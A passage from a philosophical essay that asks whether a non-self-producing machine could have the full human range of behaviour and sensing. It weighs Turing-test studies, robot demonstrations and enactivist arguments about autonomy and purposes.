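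A human body has vastly more variables, and how detailed a substitute must be depends on how many of them affect behaviour. Many metabolic states presumably have the same behavioural effects, and *T* can treat these as one. If it can merge enough of them, a fairly simple substitute will do. If small chemical differences inside cells regularly change what people say and do, the substitute will have to be very detailed, and perhaps only something very like a cell could work fast enough in so little space. Harrison and colleagues report that the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro find little evidence that different materials realise the same mental functions. Harrison's group prefers a view drawn from Mazviita Chirimuuta, that living material can be crucial to how the nervous system works even though other systems could perform the same functions. The functionalist reply therefore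 shifts the burden of proof without showing that anyone could build the substitute.

Responses to things nobody has foreseen may be the hardest to replace. Suppose an unknown gas leaks into the room where Ruth and her double are reading. It has no smell, but it interferes with a reaction in Ruth's cells, so she gets a headache and goes outside, while the double keeps reading. Its designers could add a detector for this gas afterwards, but countless other chemicals might affect a human body, and Ruth's metabolism reacts to them without any preparation. A capsule of human enzymes would let the double react to some of them.

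If the full range of our capacities includes reacting to every such chemical, this is the best candidate for something that only a living system could do. But it is a poor basis for denying that the living dead are possible. The double can notice discomfort, complain about it and leave the room when something else causes it, so it lacks one trigger for a capacity it otherwise has. An autopoietic enactivist who relied on this example would have to rule out the living dead solely because poisons affect them differently. The example gives no reason to think that a machine could not see, talk or plan as well as Ruth.

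## Whether the question is empirical, and what the evidence shows

Degenaar and O'Regan think that only evidence can show whether the living dead are possible. They think evidence has no bearing on behavioural zombies, because they find the idea nonsensical. Whether they are right about the living dead depends on what "possible" means, and on whether the question is about the machine's behaviour or its experience.

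### Three questions about the living dead

One can ask whether the description of the living dead makes sense, whether the laws of nature allow anything to fit it, and whether anything that fitted it would be conscious. An experiment could directly answer only the question about natural law.

The definitions are enough to tell whether the description makes sense. "Has our full range of behavioural and sensing capacities" (B) is about what a system can do, while "lacks autopoiesis" (not A) is about where its parts come from. The two are consistent as long as the range excludes growth and healing.

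Some impossible things have coherent descriptions, however. People who knew no chemistry could have believed in water that contains no hydrogen without contradicting themselves, but many philosophers hold that such water is impossible in the strongest sense, because being H₂O is what makes something water. An autopoietic enactivist might hope that biologists will similarly discover that having a full range of human capacities consists in self-production. But unlike water, the ability to point to a red cup has no hidden nature to discover, because anything that can reliably point to the cup has that ability, however it does so.

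Whether the laws of nature allow the living dead is an empirical question. Engineers could answer it by building one, and scientists might answer it by finding a law that rules them out. The living dead could be possible even if nobody ever builds one, since a physically possible machine can still cost too much to build.

The question about consciousness is different. Suppose engineers build the battery-powered machine, and a sensorimotor enactivist and an autopoietic enactivist spend a year with it. Both accept that it has our capacities, so both expect it to describe the sunset, complain about noise and overlook things when it is busy. At the end of the year they would still disagree about its experience, because it would have done only what they both expected.

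Degenaar and O'Regan describe the possibility of the living dead as an empirical issue "regarding machine consciousness". On their theory, anything with human behaviour and sensing is conscious, so a machine that had both without self-producing organisation would be conscious. An autopoietic enactivist would conclude from the same machine that behavioural zombies exist. Building it would therefore establish machine consciousness only if sensorimotor enactivism is true.

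Their claim that zombies are nonsensical also depends on their theory. They argue that the concept of conscious perception is tied to the behaviour from which people learn it, and admit they have not shown this. They are right that no experiment could settle the matter, but that doesn't make their claim less controversial.

### How strongly B requires A

So far, everything with our full range of capacities has been alive. There are several possible explanations, and they support claims of very different strength.

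Nobody has ever found a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, or one of enriched uranium. Nothing in physics prevents the gold sphere, which happens not to exist. The uranium sphere is impossible because it would explode long before it reached that size. A sphere with corners is impossible in a stronger sense, because its description contradicts itself.

| Why everything with B has been alive | Are the living dead possible? | What an autopoietic enactivist must say about non-living behavioural zombies |
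|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built the right machine yet (like the gold sphere) | Yes | They could exist |
| Natural law prevents such a machine (like the uranium sphere) | Not in nature, but they are conceivable | They cannot exist in nature, but they are conceivable |
| The description contradicts itself (like the sphere with corners) | No | They make no sense |

An autopoietic enactivist who wants to reject zombies as firmly as Degenaar and O'Regan do needs to establish the claim in the last row. Arguments about metabolism, energy or the limits of robots can establish at most the claim in the middle row.

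Let □ₙ mean "necessarily, given the laws of nature". A discovery about nature might show that □ₙ(B → A), but ◇(B ∧ ¬A) would still be true, because a system with B but not A would be logically possible under other laws. The dilemma depends only on that logical possibility, so an autopoietic enactivist would still have to accept that behavioural zombies are logically possible.

This may not trouble an autopoietic enactivist much. The conceivable zombie is a battery-powered machine in a universe with different physics, so it is not a physical duplicate of anyone. Thompson could accept it and still find Chalmers's zombie incomprehensible, but he could not call both incomprehensible for the same reason.

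A natural limit would not count against sensorimotor enactivism either, because it would make autopoiesis only an enabling condition for rich perceptual capacities. Degenaar and O'Regan rightly conclude that the empirical question does not decide between the two theories. But if a working machine were built, autopoietic enactivists would have to accept that there are real zombies, whereas a natural limit would require no such concession from sensorimotor enactivists.

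### What successes and failures would prove

One machine that behaved and sensed like a human without self-producing organisation would show that the living dead are physically possible. Failed attempts to build one cannot prove that they are impossible, because those attempts test only the designs people have tried. Many attempts to build a powered aeroplane had failed by 1900, for example, but the Wright brothers flew one in 1903.

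Repeated failure to build something is much stronger evidence that it is impossible when a well-tested theory explains the failure. Inventors have kept failing to build perpetual-motion machines, and the conservation of energy implies that every such design must fail, including those nobody has thought of. An autopoietic enactivist would need a comparable law connecting behaviour with self-production, and the arguments from metabolism have not established one.

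Success is hard to establish because B is a capacity, and a capacity covers situations that may never arise. Checking that a machine lacks autopoiesis is much easier, and can be done by finding out who made its parts.

Suppose testers put a machine in *n* situations chosen at random from everything that a person might meet, and it always responds as a person might. If the machine fails in a proportion *p* of all such situations, its chance of never failing in the test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 situations without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the machine fails less than about three times in a thousand. If a person meets 1,000 situations in a day, the machine might still do something inhuman about three times a day. The calculation assumes a fair sample of situations, so testers would learn much less from 1,000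 very similar tasks.

A machine that has only part of B still shows that this part does not require self-production. If one machine can hold a conversation and another can make coffee, neither ability requires self-production. But it does not follow that a single non-living machine could do everything a person does, because combining the abilities might require life.

### A test that varies self-maintenance

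Comparing an animal with a robot can't show whether life makes the difference to behaviour, because the two also differ in their bodies, their controllers and what they have learned. A better experiment would hold the task and the controller fixed and vary only how the system keeps itself going.

The living missile, which gets nutrients only when its guidance succeeds, is a useful model. It differs from an ordinary missile in two ways: it produces itself, and its survival depends on how well it performs. An experiment with four groups, one for each combination of these properties, could separate their effects.

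| Group | Who makes the replacement parts? | Whose success determines the supplies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system itself, from raw materials | Its own |
| 2 | The system itself, from raw materials | That of a partner in group 1 |
| 3 | A factory | Its own |
| 4 | A factory | That of a partner in group 3 |

All the systems would start with the same controller and learning method and do the same task, such as collecting objects from a cluttered room. Both systems in each pair would receive the same supplies at the same times, but only one could influence those supplies through its actions, an arrangement psychologists call a yoked control.

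If group 3 did better than group 4, that would show the benefit of having something at stake without self-production. Comparing group 1 with group 3 would show what self-production adds, provided group 3 had gauges that gave it the same information about its own condition as group 1 got from making its parts. Otherwise, a gap between them might only reflect missing information, which is what led one of Egbert's controllers to let its simulated bacterium die.

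The experimenters would then introduce problems nobody had prepared the systems for, such as a damaged limb or an unfamiliar kind of object. If group 1 coped better than group 3 no matter how good the gauges became, self-production would contribute something hard to replace. If better gauges closed the gap, an engineer could get the same benefit from a machine that did not produce itself.

Groups 1 and 2 need machines that make their own parts, which even the self-assembling Truss Links do not do, so the first version would probably have to be a simulation. Egbert's 2013 study kept the metabolism fixed and compared controllers. This one would keep the controller fixed and vary the metabolism. Results from simple simulated agents would not automatically apply to people, but repeating the test with more capable agents would show whether the advantage of self-production grew with their abilities.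 An autopoietic enactivist who denies that the living dead are possible should expect the advantage to grow.

### Conversation in writing and speech

Nobody has run that experiment, so the evidence concerns how much of B existing machines can match. None of the machines below makes its own parts, so they all lack autopoiesis.

Researchers have tested written conversation under controlled conditions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), reports two studies of large language models, programs that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a third study with longer conversations.

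Each game followed Turing's format, with an interrogator messaging the person and the machine side by side on a split screen. Interrogators who could not tell them apart would pick the machine as the human about half the time. The two shorter studies together had 1,023 games, with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The longer study had 396 games with 205 people. The studies included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

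| Machine | Time limit | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5, with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
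| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without it, the models did much worse, even though they were told that they were in a Turing test and had to pass as human. They could evidently produce humanlike conversation but did not adopt a convincing manner without being given one.

The 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 is impressive, but interrogators still detected a difference between the model and a human. If the two had seemed exactly alike, the figure would have been close to 50 per cent. Interrogators misread the difference, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the human 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others. This reply is fair as far as B is concerned, because the living dead have to behave as some person might, not as the average person does.

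A more serious limitation is what the interrogators talked about. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the shorter games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen are not sure whether these tactics helped or skilful interrogators happened to use them. If the tactics did help, the models match people less well in unusual situations than in ordinary chat, and B covers both. Jones and Bergen also leave expert judges and conversations of an hour or more to future research.

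A later small test in Finnish had a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final identifications in 36 games and were undecided in the other three. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, however, the result is compatible with a true accuracy among judges of anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

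Careful comparison can still reveal differences between human and machine-written conversation that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models were shown two dialogues, one between two people and one between a person and a machine, and had to pick the one between two people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 77.92 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Going undetected in such a comparison is a stricter standard than convincing the person on the other end.

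Machines did far worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. Online participants then listened to these dialogues and to conversations between people, and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was a machine. They took the speech systems for human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

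The conditions even favoured the systems in some respects. Li and colleagues removed recordings in which a system revealed what it was, evened out the pauses, and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not yet imitate. The systems fell short mostly in how they spoke. Raters scored them close to people for logic and for remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they expressed emotion poorly, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

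The study provides no evidence that better timing or intonation requires self-production. An autopoietic enactivist might cite this result because people breathe to support their metabolism, but the listeners only heard a sound, and a machine can produce the sound of a breath without needing air. The tests also ended in September 2025, and newer systems may do better.

### Sight and touch

Sensing is harder to assess from public demonstrations, because they usually show only whether a robot completed a task. In May 2026 the American company Figure AI livestreamed humanoid robots sorting packages. According to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026), each robot had to find a package's barcode in its camera images, pick up the package and place it barcode-down on a conveyor belt. If a package ended up the wrong way round, the robot might have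 misjudged where the barcode was, or seen the barcode correctly but fumbled the package.

The same problem affects touch. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that Figure describes its control system as combining vision, touch, body awareness and movement. But the number of packages sorted does not show what touch contributed. A person can find a key among the coins in a pocket without looking. A robot would have to do something similar with its cameras covered to show that it could feel shapes as people do.

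The barcode task also reveals little about perceptual capacities, because the robots expressed what they saw in only one way, by turning the barcode face down. In that respect they were more like the guided missile than a person, however well they performed the task. A test of perceptual capacities would require the same robot to express what it sees or feels in many different ways, including some that its designers had not anticipated.

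Shoppers in Shanghai came a little closer to such a test in November 2026, when six robots made by the Chinese company Agibot worked in a convenience store. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that people asked the robots to tell ordinary Coke from sugar-free Coke, put obstacles in their way, and shook a container while a robot tried to pick up food. TechSpot gives no success rate for these challenges, so they do not show how closely the robots' sensing matched a human's.

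### Bodily skill and long shifts

*Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research comparing brains with artificial neural networks, describes a proposed physical version of the conversational test. In this "embodied Turing test", an artificial system has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living counterpart. This is close to what B requires of a robot. The robot demonstrations of 2026 tested something much narrower, though some of them lasted a long time.

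Figure's robots were fast at their one task, sorting packages. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) reports more than 10,000 packages in the first eight hours, and techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* gives the later total. Both figures work out at about 2.9 seconds a package, close to the human average of about three seconds given by the company's chief executive.

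The robots could work at this speed because their controller ran at two rates. According to Tech Times, one neural network interpreted the scene and chose goals seven to nine times a second, while another turned its output into joint commands 200 times a second. The 2026 version added a network for walking and balance, trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The machine thus acquired a human skill without the metabolism that originally supported it.

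However, these 64 hours were a poor sample of the situations a person meets. The packages kept looping back down the same chute. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* notes that some observers had seen the same task in a one-hour video almost a year before, so the livestream was weak evidence of general ability. The robots also made mistakes that people would easily have corrected, such as the dropped boxes that Infobae says stayed on the floor because the robot could not retrieve them.

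No single robot worked for the full 64 hours. By then, four were taking turns. According to Fox News, Figure says that a robot with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes its place. This kept the conveyor running, but it meant the run tested the fleet and the people who maintained it rather than a single robot. The battery-powered machine in the thought experiment may need such help too, since it cannot renew its own parts. We don't know how often it would need help or whether it could cope in the meantime.

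The work in the Shanghai shop was more varied, with stock to replace, food to prepare and real customers. TechSpot reports that the six robots completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours, an average of one task per robot every five minutes. These included giving 683 greetings, fetching 369 items and making 147 coffees. Four of the six robots passed the company's assessment. The robot that patrolled the shelves was too slow and showed too little initiative in restocking them. The cleaning robot came across a full bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop.

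A full bin is an ordinary problem, and almost any human cleaner would know several ways to deal with it. The robot's failure is therefore more revealing than many more successful greetings would be. But the robot may have failed because its training did not include full bins or because it planned its route badly, so the failure is not evidence of a need for self-production in particular. It is also unclear how independent the successful robots were, because the account TechSpot relies on does not cover whether any needed charging, maintenance or human help.

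Robots may be improving quickly at repetitive work. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that the robots' success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent by July. At 98 per cent, a robot handling one part a minute would still make nine or ten mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Whether that matches a human worker depends on the human error rate for the same parts, and on how many of the mistakes the robot could correct on its own.

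These results make it hard to argue that a few minutes of convincing written conversation, or fast, repetitive sorting, requires autopoiesis. They provide much less evidence about B as a whole, because they came from different machines. The models in the conversation studies had no bodies to control, and nobody tested whether the package sorters could converse. The longest conversation in the three-party tests lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to form a friendship or learn a trade.

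A more demanding trial would put one machine in an unfamiliar flat with a person for a month. It would have to cook, find things in the dark, learn the neighbours' names, and remember on the thirtieth day what had annoyed its flatmate on the second. Someone else could charge it and replace its worn parts, since the living dead do not have to produce themselves.

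## Whether a non-living system could have purposes and meanings of its own

Suppose a machine completed that month in the flat. It cooked, found the fuse box in the dark, and stopped opening the window at night because its flatmate had complained. An autopoietic enactivist could accept all this and still say that the machine never really saw the window and that the complaint meant nothing to it. On this view, the living dead would only appear to sense things, and any meaning in their behaviour would come from the people around them.

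A guided missile turns left when its target moves left whether or not anyone is watching, and Degenaar and O'Regan mean little more than this by a sensing capacity. Thompson's charge that observers supply the purposes and meanings therefore can't cover everything about the missile. But the standard that makes a turn right or wrong does seem to come from people. A missile that hits an aeroplane succeeds by its designers' standard, even though it destroys itself. When a bacterium fails to find sugar and starves, enactivists think it has failed by its own standard, whatever anyone else makes of it.

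An enactivist could define sensing so that only self-producing systems do it, but that would not escape the dilemma any better than counting growth and healing among our capacities. The claim that things can matter only to a self-producing system is more useful as a defence of the dilemma's first premise, that consciousness requires autopoiesis. If the claim is true, and perceiving involves things mattering, we have a reason to believe that premise.

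### Having something to lose

The idea that self-production makes things matter goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In Wheeler's account of how Thompson uses the idea, metabolism keeps replacing an organism's material, so the organism is never identical with the material that composes it at a given moment. It is free of its material in this sense, but it needs to take in more to stay free, a condition called needful freedom. An organism must also keep moving beyond its present state, which Thompson calls self-transcendence. Wheeler compares this with Martin Heidegger's account of human life, in which a person meets every situation as a range of possible futures.

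The battery-powered machine has the need, since it must have electricity, but not the freedom, since it consists of the same metal and plastic until somebody replaces a part. A machine with a supply of spare parts comes closer, because after twenty years it might contain none of its original material, but it changes parts only because they wear out. It could carry on unchanged if its parts never wore out, whereas a cell that kept the same molecules for ever would have no metabolism.

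Thompson also draws on Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described organisms as natural purposes. In a watch, as in an animal, each part is there for the sake of the others. But a watchmaker arranged the parts of the watch for his own reasons, while the parts of an animal produce one another. Thompson takes autopoiesis to explain this difference. He calls an organism's purposes immanent, meaning that they come from how the whole system is organised and not from a designer.

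Di Paolo connected this with adaptivity in 2005. An adaptive system can tell better conditions from worse ones, but on his view it does so on its own behalf only if its adaptivity rests on autopoiesis. Otherwise an observer is once again doing the attributing, as with the missile. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A self-producing system exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
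2. Some conditions therefore help it to go on existing, and others threaten it.
3. If it can register which way things are going and act accordingly, those conditions are better or worse for the system itself.
4. A system that does not produce itself has no such standard of its own, so nothing matters to it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The fourth does not follow from the others, because they describe only one way of acquiring a standard, and there may be more.

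Danger alone is not enough for the third step. If an engineer fitted the battery-powered machine with a bomb that went off when the battery was flat, the machine's existence would depend on finding a socket in time. It already has a gauge and tends to act on the reading. Yet sockets would hardly seem to matter to it more than they did before. An enactivist can explain this by pointing out that the engineer added the danger from outside, and that the machine still does nothing that makes it the thing it is. A cell, by contrast, consists in the activity that keeps it from falling apart. For the same reason, building a robot out of soft, easily damaged materials would not by itself give it purposes of its own.

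### Whether a purpose needs the right history

Degenaar and O'Regan reply partly by asking how much autonomy a perceiver needs. In 2008 Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka compared a system that does not help determine its own organisation to a train on tracks that someone else has laid. On this demanding view, a robot's aims are not fully its own if a designer gave them to it. Degenaar and O'Regan also describe a weaker view, on which an aim belongs to a system if the system now tends to pursue it, wherever the tendency came from. For example, people's liking for sweet food is their own even if they have it because sweet food helped their ancestors to survive.

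Even the weaker view requires a system's behaviour to depend on something besides its present surroundings and random noise. The living dead would easily meet this requirement. For example, Ruth's double might pass the same café every morning but go in only on days when it had talked to nobody.

Degenaar and O'Regan argue against the idea that perceivers must have created their own ways of perceiving. Their example is Davidson's swampman, an imagined creature that has just come into existence by accident and so has had no time to create anything. They add that one can explain what a robot's capacity consists in without knowing whether someone designed that capacity or the robot developed it over time.

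This is a good reply to anyone who thinks purposes depend on the past. It is not an objection to needful freedom, which concerns the present, because swampman has a metabolism and so has as much to lose as we do.

The organism that a drug prevents from learning still has a metabolism. Degenaar and O'Regan note that its senses still help it to survive, and answer that the senses of a non-autopoietic robot could do the same in a hostile environment. That is true, but their opponents already accept that such a robot could keep itself going, and deny only that it would do so for its own sake. A more informative example would keep the learning and remove the metabolism, as the living dead thought experiment does.

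Another question is whose perceptions these are. Thompson describes a "body-body problem", the task of relating the body as a person experiences it to the body as a living organism. He relates the two through sensorimotor activity, but thinks the perceiving self must be autonomous. Degenaar and O'Regan object that a theory of seeing red has to explain the experience of red, not the experience of being a body that sees red.

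Netland finds this too quick. A person who runs a finger round the rim of a cup feels the cup and, at the same time, the finger moving and the cup pressing back. They don't attend to the finger, but without that background sense of their own body the cup would not be present to them as it is. Netland's description is convincing for touch, but it shows that perceiving is linked to having a body, and the living dead have bodies. Degenaar and O'Regan cite a suggestion by the philosopher Julian Kiverstein that a first-person point of view depends on sensorimotor know-how, which need not depend on biological material. An autopoietic enactivist would have to show that only a self-producing body can serve as the background.

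### Why anything stands out

Perceivers rarely take in a scene neutrally. The philosophers Matthew Bower and Shaun Gallagher argue that someone who perceived only by mastering sensorimotor contingencies would perceive almost impersonally, as anybody with the same skills would. If they are right, the living dead might track everything in a room without finding any of it interesting.

Degenaar and O'Regan answer with a 1999 experiment in which people watched a basketball game and counted the passes. Many failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game, and whether they noticed depended on whether they were following the team whose colour matched the suit. People with the same perceptual skills can therefore see very different things in the same scene, depending on what they are trying to do. A perceiver's interests show in what it notices and what it misses, and the living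 dead would notice and miss things as we do.

Degenaar and O'Regan treat a friend's mood much as they treat the look of a cup. Someone who knows a friend well knows what will make them smile and expects certain responses to certain remarks. These patterns also link action to its sensory effects, but they are more complicated. Degenaar and O'Regan admit that a person could master them without caring about the friend, so they also appeal to inclinations to act, such as the tendency to comfort a sad friend. They do not claim to have a full theory of the emotional side of perception.

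Netland thinks the inclinations are what needs explaining. A cup on a desk may look like a chance to have coffee or like an obstacle where the papers should go. Its shape is the same both times, and the eyes and hands can explore it in the same ways, but its meaning for the person depends on what they need and what they are doing. Netland argues that all perception has this sort of meaning and that sensorimotor capacities alone cannot capture it. On this view, adaptive autonomy can capture it, because things then appear in relation to a being with an existence to maintain.

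His description of the cup seems right, but it does not settle whether an artificial system could have meanings of its own. A machine with our full range of behaviour would reach for the cup on some occasions and push it aside on others, for reasons connected with its other activities. We could predict which from what it had been doing beforehand. Netland would reply that a machine built to imitate this behaviour is not acting meaningfully, but then the difference between the machine and us would have to lie in something other than how it treats the cup.

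He also argues from the fact that every perceiver so far has been a living body responding to what matters to it. He thinks that anyone who says perception could occur without autonomy has detached the word from the cases that give it its meaning. But people often extend a word beyond the cases from which they learned it. They learned to talk about flying from birds and insects, and they were still talking about the same thing when they said that an aeroplane flies. The dispute is over whether perceiving is like flying in this respect, so the history of the word can't settle it.

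### Autonomy without self-production

Netland requires autonomy but not autopoiesis, which raises the question of whether the difference matters. Wheeler argues that cellular self-production adds nothing to the explanation of cognition. On Thompson's account, behaviour and intentional action, rather than a membrane, separate a nervous system from its surroundings. An insect colony's boundary is social and territorial.

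Wheeler asks what a bacterium's membrane contributes to cognition if a nervous system can be a basis for cognition without making a membrane. Autonomy already accounts for a unified system with a history of interactions, and adaptivity accounts for the difference between better and worse, so the membrane seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Thompson might say that physical production is what makes each part both a product and a producer of the others, as Kant's idea of a natural purpose requires. Wheeler replies that a part need not be a physical object. A place in a dominance hierarchy is part of an animal society, and it exists only because of the other places. By definition, the processes of an autonomous system already depend on one another in this way. So if mutual dependence gives a system purposes of its own, autonomy is enough.

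This argument weakens the claim that autonomy requires a membrane more than it supports the claim that a machine could be autonomous. A nervous system exists inside a living body, and the members of a colony or a herd are alive. These examples show that an autonomous system need not be autopoietic itself, but they do not show that a system could be autonomous with no living thing in it.

Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that such a system might come about if engineers equipped robots "not with life, but with the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life", by which he meant habits. The robot would then act to preserve one way of life rather than another, and its behaviour might be about things in the world without being based on metabolism.

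A toy example shows how a habit can depend on its own exercise. A robot can reach its charger through the kitchen or through the hall. Its kitchen habit has a strength *w*, which loses a tenth of its value every day and gains 1 whenever the robot goes that way:

*w*(tomorrow) = 0.9 × *w*(today) + 1 if the robot uses the kitchen, and 0.9 × *w*(today) if it does not.

With daily use, the habit's strength, *w*, settles at 10, where the gain balances the loss. The robot chooses the kitchen only when *w* is at least 3. If someone blocks the kitchen door for twelve days, *w* falls to 10 × 0.9¹², or about 2.8, and the robot never goes that way again, although none of its components has broken. The habit lasted only because the robot kept acting on it. It was therefore precarious in roughly the enactivists' sense, even though the robot did not make any of its own parts.

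An autonomous system needs a network of processes that sustain one another, so a single habit does not qualify. Barandiaran proposes that mental life is such a network, an "ecology" of habits. For example, playing the piano every evening depends on the habit of coming home early, which may depend on looking forward to the piano. On this view, an action is good or bad depending on whether it helps hold the network together. Barandiaran calls this sensorimotor autonomy and distinguishes its standards from biological ones. A move in backgammon can be clever even though it does nothing for the player's cells. Similarly, if an experimenter artificially made someone thirsty, the person would really intend to drink, even if the water did nothing for their body.

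Barandiaran also wants better models than enactivists used to have. *The Embodied Mind* introduced Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells, each in state 0 or 1, that update according to the states of other cells. Random events in its surroundings altered some of the cells, and its creators adjusted the rules so that odd and even sequences of these events affected the ring differently. They concluded that Bittorio brought forth a domain of significance out of random surroundings. Barandiaran objects that Bittorio could not act on its surroundings, and that they contained no regularities for it to exploit. This does make it a poor model of a perceiver. But Bittorio was a computer program, so in 1991 Varela, Thompson and Rosch were willing to speak of significance in something that was not alive.

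The living dead would need habits, since our full range of behaviour includes forming, keeping and losing them. If Ruth returned to the piano after ten years, she would stumble, and so must her double. Its designers could let its skill fade with disuse, like the robot's route through the kitchen, or store the skill permanently with a rule for how many wrong notes to play after each period without practice. It would play equally badly either way, but its skill would depend on practice only in the first case.

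The double's body lacks organisational autonomy because it would stay in one piece if someone switched it off. Its habits might form an autonomous network if they fade and support one another, but not if they are stored permanently. An enactivist who requires sensorimotor autonomy therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether one of the living dead has purposes. That enactivist also has less reason than Thompson to deny that some of the living dead could have them.

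It is still odd to say that a robot has a purpose because one of its routes becomes established through use. A river also keeps its channel open by flowing through it, and the channel silts up if someone diverts the water, but we don't normally say that the river has a purpose.

### Whether self-production gives even living things purposes

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) question the reasoning from self-production to purposes, using rivers as one of their examples. Nobody thinks that a river follows its own aims, or that lightning chooses its path to the ground. Villalobos and Ward ask why living things should be different, and compare the enactivists' answer with that of Maturana, who never concluded from the theory of autopoiesis that living things have purposes. For Maturana, living things are natural phenomena like any others and so have no goals.

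The two sides disagree first about self-determination. Thompson contrasts living things with a bank machine, which people design and control from outside. Maturana held that every physical system's own structure determines how it changes. Pressing a button starts a tape recorder, but what happens next depends on how the recorder works. In this sense a tape recorder determines itself as much as a bacterium does, so self-determination does not separate the living from the non-living.

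They also disagree about what follows from a closed loop. Villalobos and Ward compare the loop between an organism's sensing and moving to a circle, which has no beginning, end or direction. Nothing in the loop marks one part as the target of the rest. On their view, we naturally describe an animal as directed towards its environment because we watch it from within that environment. In the same way, whether a moving object is approaching or receding depends on the observer's position.

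This objection is sound against anyone who derives purposes from the sensorimotor loop alone. It is weaker against someone who starts from self-production. A cell makes its membrane but not the sugar outside it, and this difference between the two parts of the loop does not depend on the observer's point of view.

The candle flame is a harder case for enactivists. Thompson argues that sugar has value for a bacterium because of how the bacterium's metabolism works. But Villalobos and Ward point out that a flame is just as selective. Oxygen keeps it alight, and nitrogen dioxide would too, but argon would not. The flame depends on the right gas to keep burning, yet no one concludes that oxygen is valuable to the flame or that the flame seeks it. Selective dependence is even more common than that, as when hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag.

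An enactivist can reply that a flame does not regulate itself. It shrinks and goes out when oxygen runs short, whereas a bacterium short of sugar swims elsewhere. Adaptivity was supposed to capture this difference. But a thermostat also regulates, so the enactivist must say that the bacterium is special because it regulates the conditions of its own existence. We can accept that it does and still ask why continuing to exist should count as good *for* the bacterium, rather than just as what its activity tends to bring about.

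Perhaps having a purpose of the simplest kind is just being organised in this way. That standard is modest, and a machine with a network of self-sustaining habits may come close to meeting it. If having a purpose involves more than this, bacteria may not have purposes either, and self-production will not explain where ours come from. Either way, it is hard to maintain that bacteria have purposes but no machine could.

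Villalobos and Ward allow that there might be other grounds for attributing purposes to organisms, so they do not claim to have shown that organisms lack them. People clearly have purposes. If self-production does not account for these, something else about us must, and it could be something the living dead share, such as planning or living among other people. The fact that the living dead do not produce themselves would then be no reason to think they only seemed to want things.

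### What would become of life–mind continuity

A cognitive system could be non-living on Thompson's definitions. Wheeler derives this from *Mind in Life*, where cognition is sense-making, sense-making requires adaptive autonomy, and life is autopoiesis plus cognition. Everything alive is therefore cognitive, but an adaptively autonomous robot with no autopoietic parts would be cognitive without being alive. Thompson writes elsewhere in the book that minimal autonomy requires autopoiesis. If that held for all autonomy, nervous systems would not be autonomous, which Thompson cannot accept, so Wheeler takes his considered view to be the one that allows non-living cognition.

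Thompson appears to agree with Di Paolo that a system's purposes are its own only if it is autopoietic (self-producing). This has the awkward consequence that the robot would make sense of its surroundings by its own standards but have only the purposes its designers gave it. Wheeler finds a worse problem in a system made partly of living tissue and partly of technology. Its purposes would be half its own and half borrowed, although they are supposed to belong to the whole system. Thompson could resolve this by accepting that autonomy is enough for having purposes, but he would then have to give up the claim that purposes require self-production, and with it his explanation of what the missile lacks.

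How the living dead would affect the thesis of life–mind continuity depends on the version of the thesis. Their existence alone would not refute any version, because a defender could always deny that they had minds. The table shows what would follow if one of the living dead did have a mind.

| Version of continuity | What a living dead system with a mind would show |
|---|---|
| Life and cognition are the same thing | This version is false |
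| Cognition is adaptive autonomy, and life is cognition plus autopoiesis | This version survives if the system is adaptively autonomous, and is false if it is not |
| Mind is an enrichment of features of life that are not themselves mental | This version survives as an account of how minds arose on Earth, but not as a claim about all possible minds |
| Genes and brains contribute to their results in similar ways | This version survives |

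In the second version, life is cognition plus autopoiesis, which makes life an enriched form of cognition. This is surprising, because one would expect mind to be an enriched form of life. Wheeler thinks the third version is more natural because it allows minds to develop from something mindless. He worries that if even bacteria have minds in any serious sense, the theory obscures the problem of where minds come from instead of solving it.

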